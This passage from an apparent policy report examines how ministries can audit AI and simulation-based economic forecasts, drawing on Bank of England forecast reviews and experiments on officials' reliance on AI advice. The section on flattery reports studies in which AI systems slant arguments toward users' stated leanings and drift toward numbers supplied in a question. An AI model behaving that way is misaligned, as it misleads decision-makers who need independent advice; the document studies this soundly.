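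Searching can still be worthwhile when the policies' true effects differ. If those effects also have a standard deviation of 1, the policy that looks best out of ten will have a simulated gain of 2.2 on average and an actual gain of 1.1. The ministry does better than by choosing at random, but it should expect only half the gain the simulator predicts.

Errors in a simulation become more dangerous when a computer searches it for the best policy. In the AI Economist, which Stephan Zheng and colleagues published in 2022, simulated workers learned by trial and error how to respond to taxes while a simulated government learned which taxes to set. *Shachi* (2025), a framework for agent simulations, traces EconAgent's economy back to this work. The workers adapted to each tax schedule, which addressed part of the Lucas critique, but they were maximising a measure of well-being that the researchers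 had chosen. A government that tries thousands of tax schedules on such workers will find the taxes that work best for them, even if those taxes work only because the researchers described people wrongly.

Dubey and colleagues train a language model to set policy in their six DSGE simulators, using a score for economic stability as the reward. The tables for their main comparison still contain placeholders instead of results, so there is no evidence yet that the training improves policy even inside the simulators. When they chose the actions by hand, cutting interest rates in a simulated recession made the score worse, probably because the score covered too short a period to include most of the benefits. A language model trained on that score would learn to leave rates unchanged in a recession.

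They write that the output is not a recommendation for any real government, and they plan to report each simulator's result as well as the worst one. Reporting the worst result is a sensible defence against simulator error. If six simulators had independent errors and the ministry judged each policy by its worst result, the best of ten worthless policies would appear to lose about 0.3 on average instead of gaining 1.5. Real DSGE models share many assumptions, so the protection would be weaker, and judging policies this way would also reject some good ones.

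### Four tests in order

The ministry should test a simulation in stages, starting with the cheapest, and stop if it fails one.

Validation can start with individual answers. The auditor takes a few thousand employers from an unpublished survey, hides some of their answers and asks the system to predict them. Its predictions should be more accurate than always guessing the most common answer. To test whether the personas matter, the auditor should then give the system a different employer's profile. In the Hong Kong project, accuracy was 74.4% with the right profile, 71.2% with no profile and 69.6% with someone else's. The auditor should also reword the questions and, where relevant, ask them in another language.

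Next, the auditor compares the simulation's answers for small firms, rural areas and minorities with real ones, checking the whole distribution as well as the average. The Hong Kong simulation's older households would probably fail this test because they all make the same choice, unlike real people over 65. A survey of 100 people can be off by about 10 percentage points either way, so she may need to survey extra people from small groups.

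A system that passes both tests may still be wrong about how people respond to change, as the Chinese tax cut showed. The auditor should test it on past subsidies or tax changes whose effects researchers have measured, preferably in studies published after the model's training data ended. She should score the predicted change, not the predicted level, and compare it with a forecast of no change. If replacing the language model changes the predicted effect from positive to negative, the ministry shouldn't use the simulation to choose a policy.

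The last test is to predict something that hasn't happened yet. Lin, Yin and colleagues came close to this in *Uncovering Salience-Driven Dynamics in Consumer Confidence with Generative Social Simulation* (2026). They simulated households' confidence in the economy and compared it with official indices for January 2023 to September 2026, a period they hadn't used to tune the simulation. The simulation's errors were about 13% smaller than those of the best rival method in the EU and Japan, but only 1% smaller in the United States. In a study they registered in advance, they also surveyed 1,034 American adults three times between September and November 2026. As in the simulation, people's views were slow to change and different groups reacted differently to major news.

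The ministry could do the same for subsidy A. Before the launch, it would publish or seal the simulation's forecasts of how many employers of each size will have claimed the subsidy after three, six and twelve months, along with those of a simple statistical model. It would also state how large an error would count as failure and how many other subsidies it had simulated before choosing this one.

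## Learning from forecast errors as central banks and budget offices do

Sealing a forecast in advance gives the ministry a fixed number to compare with the result, but it doesn't show why the forecast was wrong. Central banks and budget offices have long experience of explaining such errors, because they publish their forecasts, act on them, and then have to account for the misses in public.

### Splitting a miss into parts

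Suppose the ministry pays subsidy A when the employment rate is 70.0%. The AI system forecasts a rate of 71.0% a year later, and the result is 70.2%. The 0.8-point miss could have several causes:

- a policy response: the government read the forecast, stopped worrying about jobs and cut its training schemes;
- a wrong conditioning assumption: energy cost more than the forecaster had assumed;
- a shock: a large carmaker went bankrupt;
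- a judgement: an official raised the system's figure by hand because employers had sounded keen;
- a bad model: employers respond less to subsidies than the system predicts.

To separate these, the auditor reruns the model that made the forecast and replaces its assumptions with what actually happened, one at a time.

| Run | Employment rate | Part of the miss, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Original forecast | 71.0% | |
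| With actual energy prices | 70.7% | 0.3 |
| With actual world demand as well | 70.5% | 0.2 |
| Result | 70.2% | 0.3 unexplained |

Wrong assumptions therefore account for 0.5 points, and 0.3 remain unexplained, though the auditor may be able to trace some of the remainder. If an official added 0.2 points by hand, removing them lowers the last rerun to 70.3%. If the ministry ran out of money after nine months, the auditor should rerun the model with a nine-month subsidy, because the condition in the original forecast was never met.

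The 0.3 points for energy still depend on the model's own estimate of how much energy prices affect employment. If the true effect is twice as large, energy accounts for all 0.6 points. If it is half as large, 0.45 points are unexplained. The rerun attributes 0.3 points to energy in either case.

Even a rerun that matched the result exactly wouldn't show how much of the rise was due to subsidy A.

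### An eight-point miss

In August 2021 the Bank of England forecast that inflation would peak at 4.0% and then fall. In the last quarter of 2022 inflation was 10.8%, 8.2 points above the forecast for that quarter. For the Bank's *Forecast Evaluation Report* (2026), staff reran the forecast to explain the difference. Energy prices accounted for about 4 points. The Bank had based its assumption about gas prices on futures markets, and by the third quarter of 2022 the assumed price was 77% below the actual price. Export prices in the rest of the world accounted for almost 1 point on the Bank's standard assumptions, and staff estimated that they added another 2 because firms passed on costs faster and more fully than usual.

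The Bank raised interest rates by 5.15 percentage points, while markets had expected a rise of 0.45. Inflation would probably have exceeded the forecast by even more without the additional increase.

Staff attribute all 3 points from export prices to global factors, but 2 of them look at least as much like a model error, because the standard model would have missed them even with the actual export prices. The energy estimate of 4 points comes from a version of the Bank's main model adopted in February 2025, after the Bank improved its treatment of energy in light of these events. A model revised after an episode tends to explain that episode well, so this estimate is not an independent check.

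Reruns were most informative for forecasts made from August 2021 onwards. On average, these underestimated inflation two years ahead by nearly 2 percentage points and wage growth by nearly 3. Replacing the assumed energy prices and other inputs with the actual ones explained little of the errors. Energy had even become cheaper than some of the forecasts assumed, which should have made inflation lower than forecast. Staff think the models underestimated how far higher prices would feed into wages and back into prices, and that workers or firms may have permanently changed how they set pay and prices. But staff had few observations to study, including only five errors for three-year forecasts.

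### The Bernanke review

The Bank had already asked Ben Bernanke, a former chair of the Federal Reserve, to review its forecasting. *Forecasting for monetary policy making and communication at the Bank of England* (Bernanke, 2024) compared the Bank's record with those of six other central banks. The table gives root mean square errors, in percentage points, for forecasts of inflation one year ahead. It leaves out the Federal Reserve, which times its forecasts differently.

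| Central bank | 2015–19 | Q2 2021 to Q3 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Bank of England | 0.64 | 4.60 |
| European Central Bank | 0.67 | 4.99 |
| Sweden | 0.38 | 5.01 |
| Canada | 0.41 | 3.07 |
| Norway | 1.02 | 3.63 |
| New Zealand | 0.65 | 4.22 |

Private forecasters of British inflation did no better than the Bank of England, with an error of 4.67 points in the later period. Their one-year errors since 2015 had a correlation of 0.97 with the Bank's. Bernanke concluded that unusually large errors were probably inevitable and that there was little reason to single out the Bank. The comparison can't show whether everyone faced the same unforeseeable shocks or made the same mistake. Bernanke acknowledged that central banks might share any faults of method.

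He was more critical of how the Bank made its forecasts. Its main model, a DSGE model called COMPASS, had no detailed energy or financial sector. It also assumed that people always expect inflation to return to 2% in the long run, so its own inflation forecasts tended to return to 2% too quickly. Staff had stopped using it to predict the effects of interest-rate changes. They relied on other models and used COMPASS mainly to combine their results consistently, often moving figures from one model to another by hand.

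Each quarter, staff made small changes to the previous forecast, usually adding new judgements to the old ones. Committee members had noticed, for example, that inflation was affecting wages more strongly than the models implied, so they adjusted the wage and inflation forecasts. These adjustments probably improved the forecasts, but Bernanke warned that constantly needing them may be a sign that the model is wrong or that the economy has changed. Lucas had noticed the same habit among forecasters in the 1970s.

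### When nobody believes the assumption

Bernanke also objected to some of the conditioning assumptions. The Bank assumes that interest rates will follow the path implied by market prices and that the government will do what it has announced. These assumptions spare the committee from predicting its own decisions or the chancellor's, but they have produced forecasts that the committee probably didn't believe.

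| Forecast | What the Bank took as given | What it forecast |
|---|---|---|
| February 2021 | The furlough scheme, which subsidised the wages of idle workers, would end on schedule, though most people expected an extension | High unemployment |
| August 2022 | The government would not help households with energy bills, though most people expected it to | High inflation and a long recession |
| November 2022 | Interest rates would rise as far as markets implied, probably further than the committee expected | A long recession |

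The government extended furlough shortly after the first forecast, and the recession that was forecast in November 2022 didn't happen. An auditor who compared only the published figures with the results would blame the model for assumptions it was given.

Standard statistical tests have the same weakness. They check whether errors average zero and whether anyone could have predicted them from information available at the time. A forecast based on an implausible interest-rate path can fail these tests even if it is right about what would happen on that path. In *Efficient forecast tests for conditional policy forecasts* (2008), the economists Jon Faust and Jonathan Wright developed tests that allow for this by implicitly estimating how far the assumed path differs from the one policymakers are likely to follow, and how strongly policy affects the outcome within the forecast period.

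Suppose staff forecast 2.5% inflation if the interest rate stays at 3%. The bank then raises the rate to 5%, each extra point lowers inflation by 0.3 points, and inflation comes in at 2.1%. Adjusted for the higher rate, the forecast would have been 1.9%, so it was 0.2 points too low, even though the original 2.5% looks 0.4 points too high. Faust and Wright applied their tests to forecasts by the Federal Reserve's staff and the Bank of England, and still found some evidence that the forecasters had not made full use of what they knew.

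Bernanke's main remedy was to publish scenarios alongside the central forecast. Some would compare different paths for interest rates, and others would show the effect of a risk such as higher energy prices, or of a mistake in the committee's view of the economy. He also recommended rerunning old forecasts with the values their inputs actually took. Some staff worried that scenarios would take too much time, and he accepted that the Bank would need better software first.

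### The critics, and what the Bank changed

Coroneo (2025), in *Forecasting for monetary policy*, tested the Bank's inflation forecasts for 2014 to 2023 more formally. One benchmark repeated the latest inflation rate, and another, an autoregressive model, extrapolated from past inflation. Between 2019 and 2023, the Bank's errors were significantly smaller than the first benchmark's at every horizon, and smaller than the second's by a significant margin up to a year ahead. At two and three years ahead, the second benchmark's average error was slightly smaller than the Bank's.

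Coroneo's results for those years depend on the scoring rule. An 8-point miss counts eight times as much as a 1-point miss if errors are scored by size, but 64 times as much if they are squared, in which case a few quarters of 2022 dominate the comparison. She also found almost no difference between the Bank and a panel of about 30 professional forecasters, perhaps partly because both assumed that interest rates would follow market prices.

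Coroneo disagreed with two of Bernanke's proposals, including his recommendation that the Bank drop its fan charts, which show a range of probabilities around each forecast. He argued that committee members adjusted the charts by hand with little quantitative basis and that the public paid them little attention. Coroneo replied that scenarios can't replace probabilities, since someone has to choose which risks to show and may leave out an important one. She is probably right, at least for auditing purposes, because an auditor can check over time whether probabilities are calibrated but can't check a scenario whose conditions never arise.

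Coroneo also disagreed with Bernanke about interest rates. Bernanke suggested giving less prominence to the forecast based on market rates, and left open whether the committee should publish its own rate path. Coroneo would let staff take responsibility for the forecast and use the path their model implies, so the committee needn't reveal its views.

By January 2026 the Bank had improved the energy part of COMPASS and changed the models it uses to compare policies so that interest rates affect the economy sooner. Its published forecast used to be the committee's "best collective judgement" and is now a "reasonable baseline" that a majority of the committee accepts. Staff prepare more scenarios, and the Bank of England's February *Monetary Policy Report* (2026) includes an annex of simulated policies. But COMPASS remains the central model, and the main forecast still assumes that interest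 rates will follow market prices.

In *Learning from forecast errors*, Abiry, Hurley and colleagues (2026) also released the Bank's evaluation software for anyone to use. It compares forecasts with simple benchmarks, using only the data available at the time, and tests for bias, but it doesn't do the reruns. They caution that no single method is likely to give a definitive answer.

An evaluation may also change very little. David Stockton, another former Federal Reserve official, reviewed the Bank of England's forecasts in 2012 and criticised its lack of systematic analysis of its errors, according to Professional Adviser's *BoE review highlights weaknesses in forecasting ability*. Bernanke was still recommending such analysis 12 years later. An internal evaluation in 2015 found bias in the unemployment forecasts, and the 2026 evaluation found that the Bank had overestimated unemployment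 at every horizon since then. A simple autoregressive model's errors in forecasting unemployment a year ahead were about 20% smaller than the Bank's, partly because of changes to the furlough scheme.

Publishing errors also brings bad publicity. The January report led to the Eastern Eye headline *Bank of England admits years of 'repeatedly wrong' inflation forecasts*. A company selling forecasts would want to avoid a headline like that.

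### Errors that grow with the policy

Besides rerunning individual forecasts, an auditor can compare governments that adopted a policy to different degrees and check whether the errors are larger where there was more of it. In 2013 Olivier Blanchard, then chief economist of the International Monetary Fund (IMF), and his colleague Daniel Leigh did this for austerity. They took forecasts from early 2010 for 26 European economies and compared the errors in growth over 2010 and 2011 with the spending cuts and tax rises each government had planned. For each extra 1% of GDP in planned austerity, output was about 1.1% lower than forecast. If the forecasters had allowed correctly for austerity, the errors would have been unrelated to it.

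Blanchard and Leigh concluded that forecasters had underestimated how much austerity reduced output. If forecasters had assumed that austerity worth 1% of GDP would reduce output by about 0.5%, the true figure was closer to 1.6%. It was important that Blanchard and Leigh used planned austerity, because governments change their actual budgets when growth disappoints.

After an early version appeared in 2012, the Financial Times objected that the result depended heavily on Greece and Germany. The European Commission pointed to rising government borrowing costs, which could have hurt growth most in the countries planning the deepest cuts. Blanchard and Leigh tested many other explanations, including high public debt and banking crises, and the estimate stayed close to 1. But the relationship was weaker in later years, and data from 26 economies in one crisis can't rule out every common cause.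 The finding is good evidence that the forecasts were too optimistic about austerity early in the crisis, but much weaker evidence about the effect of austerity in normal times.

Britain's Office for Budget Responsibility (OBR) examined some of the same years. Parliament made it responsible for the official budget forecasts, partly to stop ministers' hopes from influencing them, and the law requires it to assess their accuracy every year. The OBR had forecast a solid recovery, but by the time of its 2012 evaluation, the economy had hardly grown since 2010. It attributed the shortfall mainly to high inflation, which squeezed household spending, and to weak investment and exports. It accepted that austerity might have done more harm than it had assumed, but didn't think this was the main cause. Because all these things happened at once, one country's record isn't enough to show which explanation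 is right.

The Office for Budget Responsibility (OBR) divides the errors in its borrowing forecasts into those caused by later policy changes and those caused by the economy or its own methods. It needs the first category because it has to assume that the government will carry out its stated policies. For years it forecast revenue from annual rises in fuel duty that successive chancellors then cancelled. Errors in the OBR's forecasts can also affect the Bank of England's, because the Bank takes its assumptions about public spending and taxes from the OBR. The Bank found that higher borrowing than expected had contributed to its underestimates of GDP. An AI system that takes official forecasts as inputs will inherit their errors in the same way.

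Bank researchers have since applied Blanchard and Leigh's method to the Bank's forecasts from 2011 to 2024. They found signs that the Bank had underestimated how strongly and quickly higher interest rates lower inflation, though the results were sensitive to which years they included.

The invented ministry could use the method if its subsidy varied by region. Suppose the employment forecasts were right on average in regions without the subsidy, but 0.2 points too high where the subsidy was forecast to add 0.5 points and 0.4 points too high where it was forecast to add 1.0. The subsidy then probably had only about 60% of its forecast effect. The Commission's objection would also apply if the ministry had given the most money to regions that were about to get worse.

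### Which practices carry over to AI

Some of these practices need no change. The ministry can store each forecast with its date, assumptions and underlying data. It can keep the system's original figure alongside the one officials published, to see whether their adjustments helped. It can also run AI forecasts through the Bank's free software. An AI system can produce scenarios more easily than the Bank's staff could, including hundreds overnight, but that doesn't make them more reliable.

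Rerunning a forecast is harder with a chatbot than with COMPASS, where staff can change the energy price. If an official asks a chatbot for next year's employment rate, the answer may depend on an energy price that nobody wrote down. The ministry should therefore state the main assumptions in the original question, so that the auditor can later repeat the question with the actual values.

She would also have to ask each version of the question many times, because a language model's answers vary. If the answers have a standard deviation of 0.4 points, the difference between one answer to each version has a standard error of 0.4 × √2 = 0.57 points, which is more than the 0.5 points that the auditor attributed to assumptions in the subsidy example. With 50 answers to each version, the standard error of the difference between the averages falls to 0.08 points.

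More answers won't help if the model, like BISTRO, only extends past correlations. A rerun with a higher oil price would include the effects of the wars and booms that often accompany expensive oil, so the auditor could attribute too much of the forecast error to the oil price. Even when the rerun reveals a fault, a neural network has no energy equation that staff could repair, as the Bank's staff repaired theirs. The supplier can retrain the network, but the auditor then has to retest the whole network.

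The biggest obstacle is that AI models may be replaced before their forecasts can be checked. In January 2026, the latest three-year forecast that Bank of England staff could evaluate dated from August 2022. The Bank has used versions of its COMPASS model since 2011. But if an AI supplier replaces its model every six months and a ministry makes a three-year forecast each quarter, each version will make two forecasts, and the supplier will have withdrawn it before either can be checked. The ministry can't test the current version on the old forecasts instead, because its training data may include the results.

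A ministry that runs a model with downloadable weights on its own computers can keep a copy and rerun it years later. With a closed model, it can evaluate only forecasts whose outcomes become known while that version is still in use, such as current-quarter estimates like those in the Czech contest.

The ministry could instead pool the errors of all the versions it has used. Bank staff did something similar when they evaluated a decade of forecasts, during which they changed their models and procedures several times. The pooled errors can show whether the ministry's way of choosing, questioning and adjusting AI systems has worked, but not whether a new version forecasts well.

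## Keeping officials from relying too much or too little on the forecast

The ministry can learn from pooled errors how accurate its forecasts have been, but not whether officials use the forecasts well. An official might follow a usually accurate system when it is wrong, or overrule it when it is right.

### Measuring reliance

Overreliance means following a system's advice when one's own judgement or other evidence would have done better. Underreliance means rejecting the advice in favour of something worse. To measure either, an auditor needs to know what the official would have decided alone, what the system would have decided alone, and what the official decided with the system's help.

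Suppose an auditor gives an official 100 yes-or-no questions with known answers, such as whether a past training scheme raised employment.

| Who answers | Right answers |
|---|---|
| Official alone | 70 |
| System alone | 80 |
| Official with the system's advice | 76 |

The official would have done better by copying the system, so she seems to trust it too little, but she may also trust it too much on some questions. Suppose she and the system disagreed on 30 questions, and the system was right on 20 of them and she was right on the other 10. She switched to the system's answer on 12 of the 20 and 6 of the 10, so she relied on it too little 8 times and too much 6 times. Telling her to trust the system more would reduce the first kind of error but increase the second. If she had known which answer to trust each time, she would have got 90 right.

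For numerical forecasts, the auditor can calculate how much weight the official gives the advice:

weight = (final estimate − first estimate) ÷ (advice − first estimate).

If an official first expects subsidy A to add 0.4 percentage points to the employment rate, the system forecasts 1.0, and she settles on 0.8, she has moved two-thirds of the way to the forecast, so she has given it a weight of two-thirds. Whether that is too much or too little depends on how accurate she and the system each are. If their errors are unrelated and average zero, and hers are typically twice as large as the system's, the best weight is 2² ÷ (2² + 1²), or 80%. If they are equally accurate, it is 50%.

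*Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* (2026) describes a game in which 69 people forecast municipal tasks, saw advice and then revised their forecasts. When they saw advice from two AI systems, they gave their own first estimate about a third of the weight. That would be sensible if the three sources were about equally accurate.

### Experiments with officials and forecasters

In 2023 Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc published three Dutch experiments on whether people defer to algorithms automatically, and whether they follow advice more readily when it fits a stereotype. Participants saw a prediction of a teacher's performance that conflicted with other evidence. Some were told that it came from an algorithm, others that it came from a human expert. Neither the 605 participants in the first experiment nor the 904 in the second showed any sign of deferring more to the algorithm.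 In the second experiment, however, participants were more likely to accept a prediction of poor performance if the teacher belonged to a negatively stereotyped ethnic minority, whether the prediction came from the algorithm or the expert.

The third experiment, with 1,345 civil servants, found neither pattern. It took place soon after a scandal over a discriminatory algorithm that Dutch authorities had used to check childcare benefits, and the scandal may have made civil servants more careful. The experiments were about individual teachers rather than national policies, but a minister who already favours subsidy A might also accept a high forecast for A more readily than a low one.

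Learning to distrust a bad adviser seems to depend on finding out the right answers. Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, had people answer questions about science, logic and probability, then discuss five of them with a language model. In the first four discussions, the model argued either for the right answer every time or for the wrong one every time. When participants learned the right answer after each conversation, the model that had argued for right answers later persuaded them 67% of the time, and the one that had argued for wrong answers 21%. When they didn't, the figures were 38% and 48%, a difference that was not statistically significant. An official who asks about national subsidies is in the same position as the participants who didn't learn the right answers, because nobody can tell her what they are.

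Forecasters who work with AI don't necessarily do better than the AI alone. In a pilot study, *Human Capital, Not Model Benchmarks, Predicts Hybrid Intelligence in Forecasting* (Ming, 2026), teams of three discussed questions from the betting site Polymarket, and then each member forecast separately. The table gives their Brier scores multiplied by 100. Lower scores are better.

| Forecasters | Number | Average score |
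|---|---|---|
| AI models alone | 4 | 5.5 |
| People without AI | 35 | 14.7 |
| People who mostly copied the AI | 24 | 10.4 |
| People who used it to check a guess | 9 | 31.7 |
| People who reasoned back and forth with it | 9 | 3.8 |

The 42 people with AI averaged about 13.6, slightly better than people without it and far worse than the models alone. Those who checked their own guesses against the AI had the worst scores. Ming grouped people afterwards by how they had worked, and two of the groups had only nine members each. The nine best forecasters were also more curious and more willing to admit they might be wrong, so the study can't show that their method would help anyone else.

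In a much larger experiment, reported in *AI-Augmented Predictions*, Schoenegger, Park and colleagues (2025) gave 991 people six forecasting questions and a language model to consult. Those whose model gave forecasting advice were 24% to 28% more accurate than a control group with a weaker model that gave no numerical forecasts. Even an assistant deliberately made overconfident helped. Without one unusual question that strongly affected the results, the good assistant improved accuracy by 41% and the overconfident one by 29%.

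### When officials ignore a better forecast

In 1988 the American warship USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655, killing all 290 people on board. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) recounts that the ship's combat system had correctly identified the plane as a civilian airliner, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected its output. The harm from ignoring a good economic forecast is less direct, but a finance ministry that dismisses a correct warning of recession may delay help for people who lose their jobs.

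Kahn and colleagues also compared 236 cadets at West Point, the US military academy, with 702 young members of the public. Participants had a few seconds to decide whether an aircraft was friendly, then received advice that was randomly right or wrong. In the easier rounds with AI advice, cadets switched to a wrong answer in 3.9% of trials and the public in 9.0%. Both groups rejected correct advice in about 45% of trials, which suggests that relying too little on advice is a much bigger problem than relying on it too much.

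But that 45% is probably too high. Kahn and colleagues say they counted only trials in which the advice contradicted the participant's first answer, yet their 516 cadet trials are almost exactly the number expected if they had counted every easier round with AI advice (236 cadets × 5 rounds × 44% ≈ 519). If they did count every such round, many of the apparent rejections came from cadets who were already right and had no reason to switch.

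Older experiments give clearer evidence of distrust. In 2015 Berkeley Dietvorst and colleagues reported that people who had watched an algorithm make forecasts were less willing to rely on it than people who hadn't, even when they had seen it beat a human forecaster. *User Friendly and Adaptable Discriminative AI* (2023) lists three explanations from research on this distrust: people don't tolerate an algorithm's errors, feel they lack control over the decision, or can't see how the algorithm reached its answer. People may trust language models more. In one experiment by Jones and colleagues, participants followed AI advisers 83% of the time and human advisers 65%.

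*Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) found that more experienced pathologists relied less on AI advice. This protects them when the advice is wrong, but may lead them to underuse it when it is right. A minister's senior economists could likewise underuse good AI forecasts, especially now that the Forecasting Research Institute can no longer distinguish the best AI systems from superforecasters on short-run questions.

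### Why a forecast can seem more reliable than it is

The minister sees a forecast that subsidy A would create 40,000 jobs and subsidy B 24,000, and concludes that A is better. The forecast difference is 0.4 percentage points. Suppose the system's error in forecasting that difference has a standard deviation of 0.6 points. Then there is about one chance in four that B is better. The two job figures don't show this uncertainty, and adding decimal places would make it even easier to forget.

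**Fluent explanations.** Language models can give reasons for any forecast. *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026) argues that fluent explanations make the advice seem more credible, and that a model's tone gives non-experts little help in judging the advice because it is consistent across subjects. Jones and colleagues found that a conversation with a model was much more persuasive than its answer alone, but models arguing for the truth had an advantage only when participants were already very confident in their own answers. Discussing a forecast with a model can therefore persuade an official to accept it even if it is a bad one.

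**Flattery.** A model may also slant its answers towards what the user seems to want. Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, had 1,500 people make decisions that included forecasting the stock market and stating their support for public policies. Participants said which way they were leaning, and some then talked to an AI. The AI was 29 percentage points more likely to raise an argument if that argument supported the participant's leaning.

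The AI brought the decisions of people with opposite leanings closer together, by 0.22 standard deviations, although 82% of 249 researchers surveyed had predicted it would push them further apart. Making the AI more flattering weakened this effect but did not reverse it. Conlon and Schwardmann think users expect some flattery and discount it, while learning from the facts and counterarguments. Their results suggest that ordinary flattery makes advice less useful without making it worse than no advice.

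A model's forecast can shift towards a number it is given, even when nobody is seeking praise. *From SEC Filings to Financial Signals* (2026) tested models that forecast companies' earnings from their official filings. When the models were also given the consensus of professional analysts, the share of their forecasts within the analysts' range rose from 41% to 60%, but their errors grew. If an official includes the finance ministry's forecast in her question, the model may move towards that number, and she may mistake its answer for independent confirmation.

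An auditor can test whether the minister's stated preference changes the forecasts in much the same way as she would test for steering. She would say in half of the questions that the minister prefers subsidy A and in the other half that he prefers B, then compare the average forecasts.

### When every department asks the same system

Departments may come to depend on one forecaster without anyone deciding that they should. *Is generative AI really changing public sector work?* (2026), a survey in several countries, found that ChatGPT, Copilot and Gemini dominate public-sector use, largely because individuals adopted them. The European Commission's Joint Research Centre (2026) interviewed 31 people in eight public administrations and found that civil servants often use commercial tools outside official channels, though they worry about over-reliance and losing skills.

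Morris and Shin (2002), in *Social Value of Public Information*, explain how a shared source can crowd out independent judgement. In their model, people want to be right about the economy, but also want to act like everyone else. Applied to government departments, each would choose

planning assumption = (1 − r) × (its best estimate of the truth) + r × (what it expects others to assume),

where r measures how much it cares about matching the others. Each department has its own estimate, with precision β, and sees a shared forecast with precision α. Precision is 1 divided by the average squared error. The weight that each department ends up giving the shared forecast is

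α ÷ (α + (1 − r)β).

A department that cared only about accuracy would give the shared forecast a smaller weight, α ÷ (α + β). The forecast gets extra weight because every department knows that the others have seen it too. If r is 0.75 and both sources are equally precise, its weight is 80% instead of 50%.

The table shows the effect on a department's average squared error when r is 0.75. If the department used only its own estimate, that error would be 1.

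| Precision of the shared forecast, relative to the department's own | Weight on the shared forecast | Average squared error |
|---|---|---|
| No shared forecast | 0% | 1.00 |
| 0.1 | 29% | 1.33 |
| 0.5 | 67% | 1.00 |
| 1 | 80% | 0.68 |
| 4 | 94% | 0.22 |

A poor shared forecast makes every department less accurate, because each gives it too much weight.

The main objection, which Svensson (2005) made in a comment on the paper, is that more public information is good except in very special circumstances. In this model, making the shared forecast slightly more precise can do harm only if the forecast is less than an eighth as precise as people's own information. If the two are equally precise, people are always better off with the shared forecast than without it. In their reply, Morris, Shin and Tong acknowledged that Svensson's comment opened a debate about how large the effect is in practice.

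In later work, *Limited higher order beliefs and the welfare effects of public information* finds that public information always helps in this model if people think only a few steps ahead about what others will do, as they do in experiments. But *Optimal Policy Intervention and the Social Value of Public Information* (James and Lawler, 2007) finds that the case against publishing becomes considerably stronger if the central bank can also act on its information directly.

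Svensson's objection is convincing for a single department using a good AI forecaster, but a government with many departments also benefits when their errors are independent, because averaging their estimates partly cancels those errors. Suppose ten departments each make their own estimate, with unrelated errors and an average squared error of 1. Averaging the ten estimates reduces this to 0.10. If all ten then give 80% of the weight to an equally precise AI forecast, each department's error falls to 0.68, but the error of their average rises to 0.64 because they all share the AI's mistake. Real departments already use many of the same statistics, so their errors are probably correlated to begin with, and sharing a forecast would increase the error of their average by less.

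The government can avoid most of this loss by collecting the ten estimates before anyone sees the AI forecast, then counting that forecast once, as an eleventh estimate. The average squared error would then be 0.09. The finance ministry would also see how much the departments disagreed, which is a useful warning of uncertainty.

### What helps at the desk

**Recording one's own estimate first.** In 2021 Zana Buçinca, Maja Malaya and Krzysztof Gajos tested several ways of making people think before accepting AI advice, including having them decide before they saw it. Among 199 participants, these methods reduced overreliance more than explaining the AI's advice did, but participants gave the lowest ratings to the methods that reduced it most.

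Withholding the advice entirely can cause underreliance instead. Ming gave a separate group a model that asked questions but never gave answers. People who would otherwise have copied an answer scored 14.9 instead of 10.4, about the same as people without AI. An official should therefore see the forecast after writing down her own, and have time to think about both. The pathologists in *Stuck on Suggestions* relied more on AI advice under time pressure, which is common in ministers' offices.

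Writing down an estimate could also make an official reluctant to change it, just as the nine forecasters who used AI to check their guesses were reluctant to change theirs. Recording a range and the evidence that would change her mind may help, though none of these experiments tested that.

*Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) cites evidence that showing a model's uncertainty helps people spot unreliable advice and reduces overreliance. The reader's training may also matter. In the aircraft experiment, West Point cadets switched answers in 8.5% of cases when told the adviser had been tested extensively, and in 4.6% when told testing was still under way. Among the public, this information made almost no difference. Printing a range next to the forecast may therefore do little to help a minister who has never learned to interpret one.

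Rival forecasts are most useful if they come from different systems. *The Wisdom of Deliberating AI Crowds* (2025) found that forecasts became more accurate when three different models reviewed one another's work, but not when three identical models did. For the subsidies, an official could show the minister two AI forecasts, a simple statistical forecast and the staff's own estimate side by side, without averaging them. If the forecasts disagree about whether A or B is better, the minister should see that before choosing.

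Organisations can require officials to give written reasons both when they follow the forecast and when they overrule it. Many would naturally ask for reasons only when an official overrules it, which makes following it the safer choice for her career, even if she doubts it. *Computer Says No* (2021) cites an experiment suggesting that people can shift blame for bad outcomes more easily when they delegate to a machine than to another person. It also cites evidence that people who feel accountable examine decisions more thoroughly and use more information.

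Requiring officials to give a short written reason whether they follow the forecast or depart from it would make it harder for them to blame the system for their decisions. The forecast itself shouldn't count as a reason. But the evidence on accountability comes partly from simulated flights, where a supervisor can soon tell whether a pilot was right. A ministry can often judge only an official's reasoning, which she could have a chatbot write.

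In the experiments by Jones and colleagues, four conversations with feedback were enough to teach people whether to trust a model. A ministry could give officials similar feedback by mixing cases with known results, taken from completed but unpublished pilots, into their ordinary work. Some files would contain the system's real forecast, and others a forecast that an auditor had deliberately made wrong. Soon after each decision, the auditor would reveal the pilot's result and whether she had altered the forecast. Officials should know that their work will include such tests, and the ministry must remove the altered forecasts before anyone acts on them.

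The auditor needs a fair number of cases. If an official follows 12 of 20 wrong forecasts, her true rate of following wrong advice could be anywhere from about 38% to 82%. Pooling results across a team would give a more useful estimate. The mix of cases also matters. Kahn and colleagues cite a review of earlier studies which found that people relied too heavily on automation more often when it was consistently accurate than when its accuracy varied. If the test files contain only easy questions that the system gets right, officials will learn to trust it on national policies where it has no record.

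Much of this evidence comes from students, pathologists and people identifying aircraft, who decided alone and quickly about questions with right answers. Ministers usually decide over several weeks, after hearing from advisers and thinking about voters and the budget, and may never see the chatbot themselves. OECD's *AI in Government* reports a Canadian test in which investors were most likely to follow financial advice from a human adviser who used AI, and had no clear preference between a human alone and AI alone. A minister may similarly trust an AI forecast more when a familiar official presents it, even if the official has added nothing to it.

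Ministries can test these countermeasures on their own staff, but they should assign them to groups at random. *Assessing Generative AI value in a public sector context* (2025) describes an experiment at a public body in which staff volunteered and mostly got the task they preferred. Technical staff were overrepresented on the data task, which may be why even those without AI scored well. For the subsidy forecasts, the ministry could randomly choose which teams record their own estimate before seeing the system's forecast and which see the forecast straight away, then compare the two groups' accuracy on the hidden test cases.

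## Setting rules for commissioning, disclosing and using the forecasts

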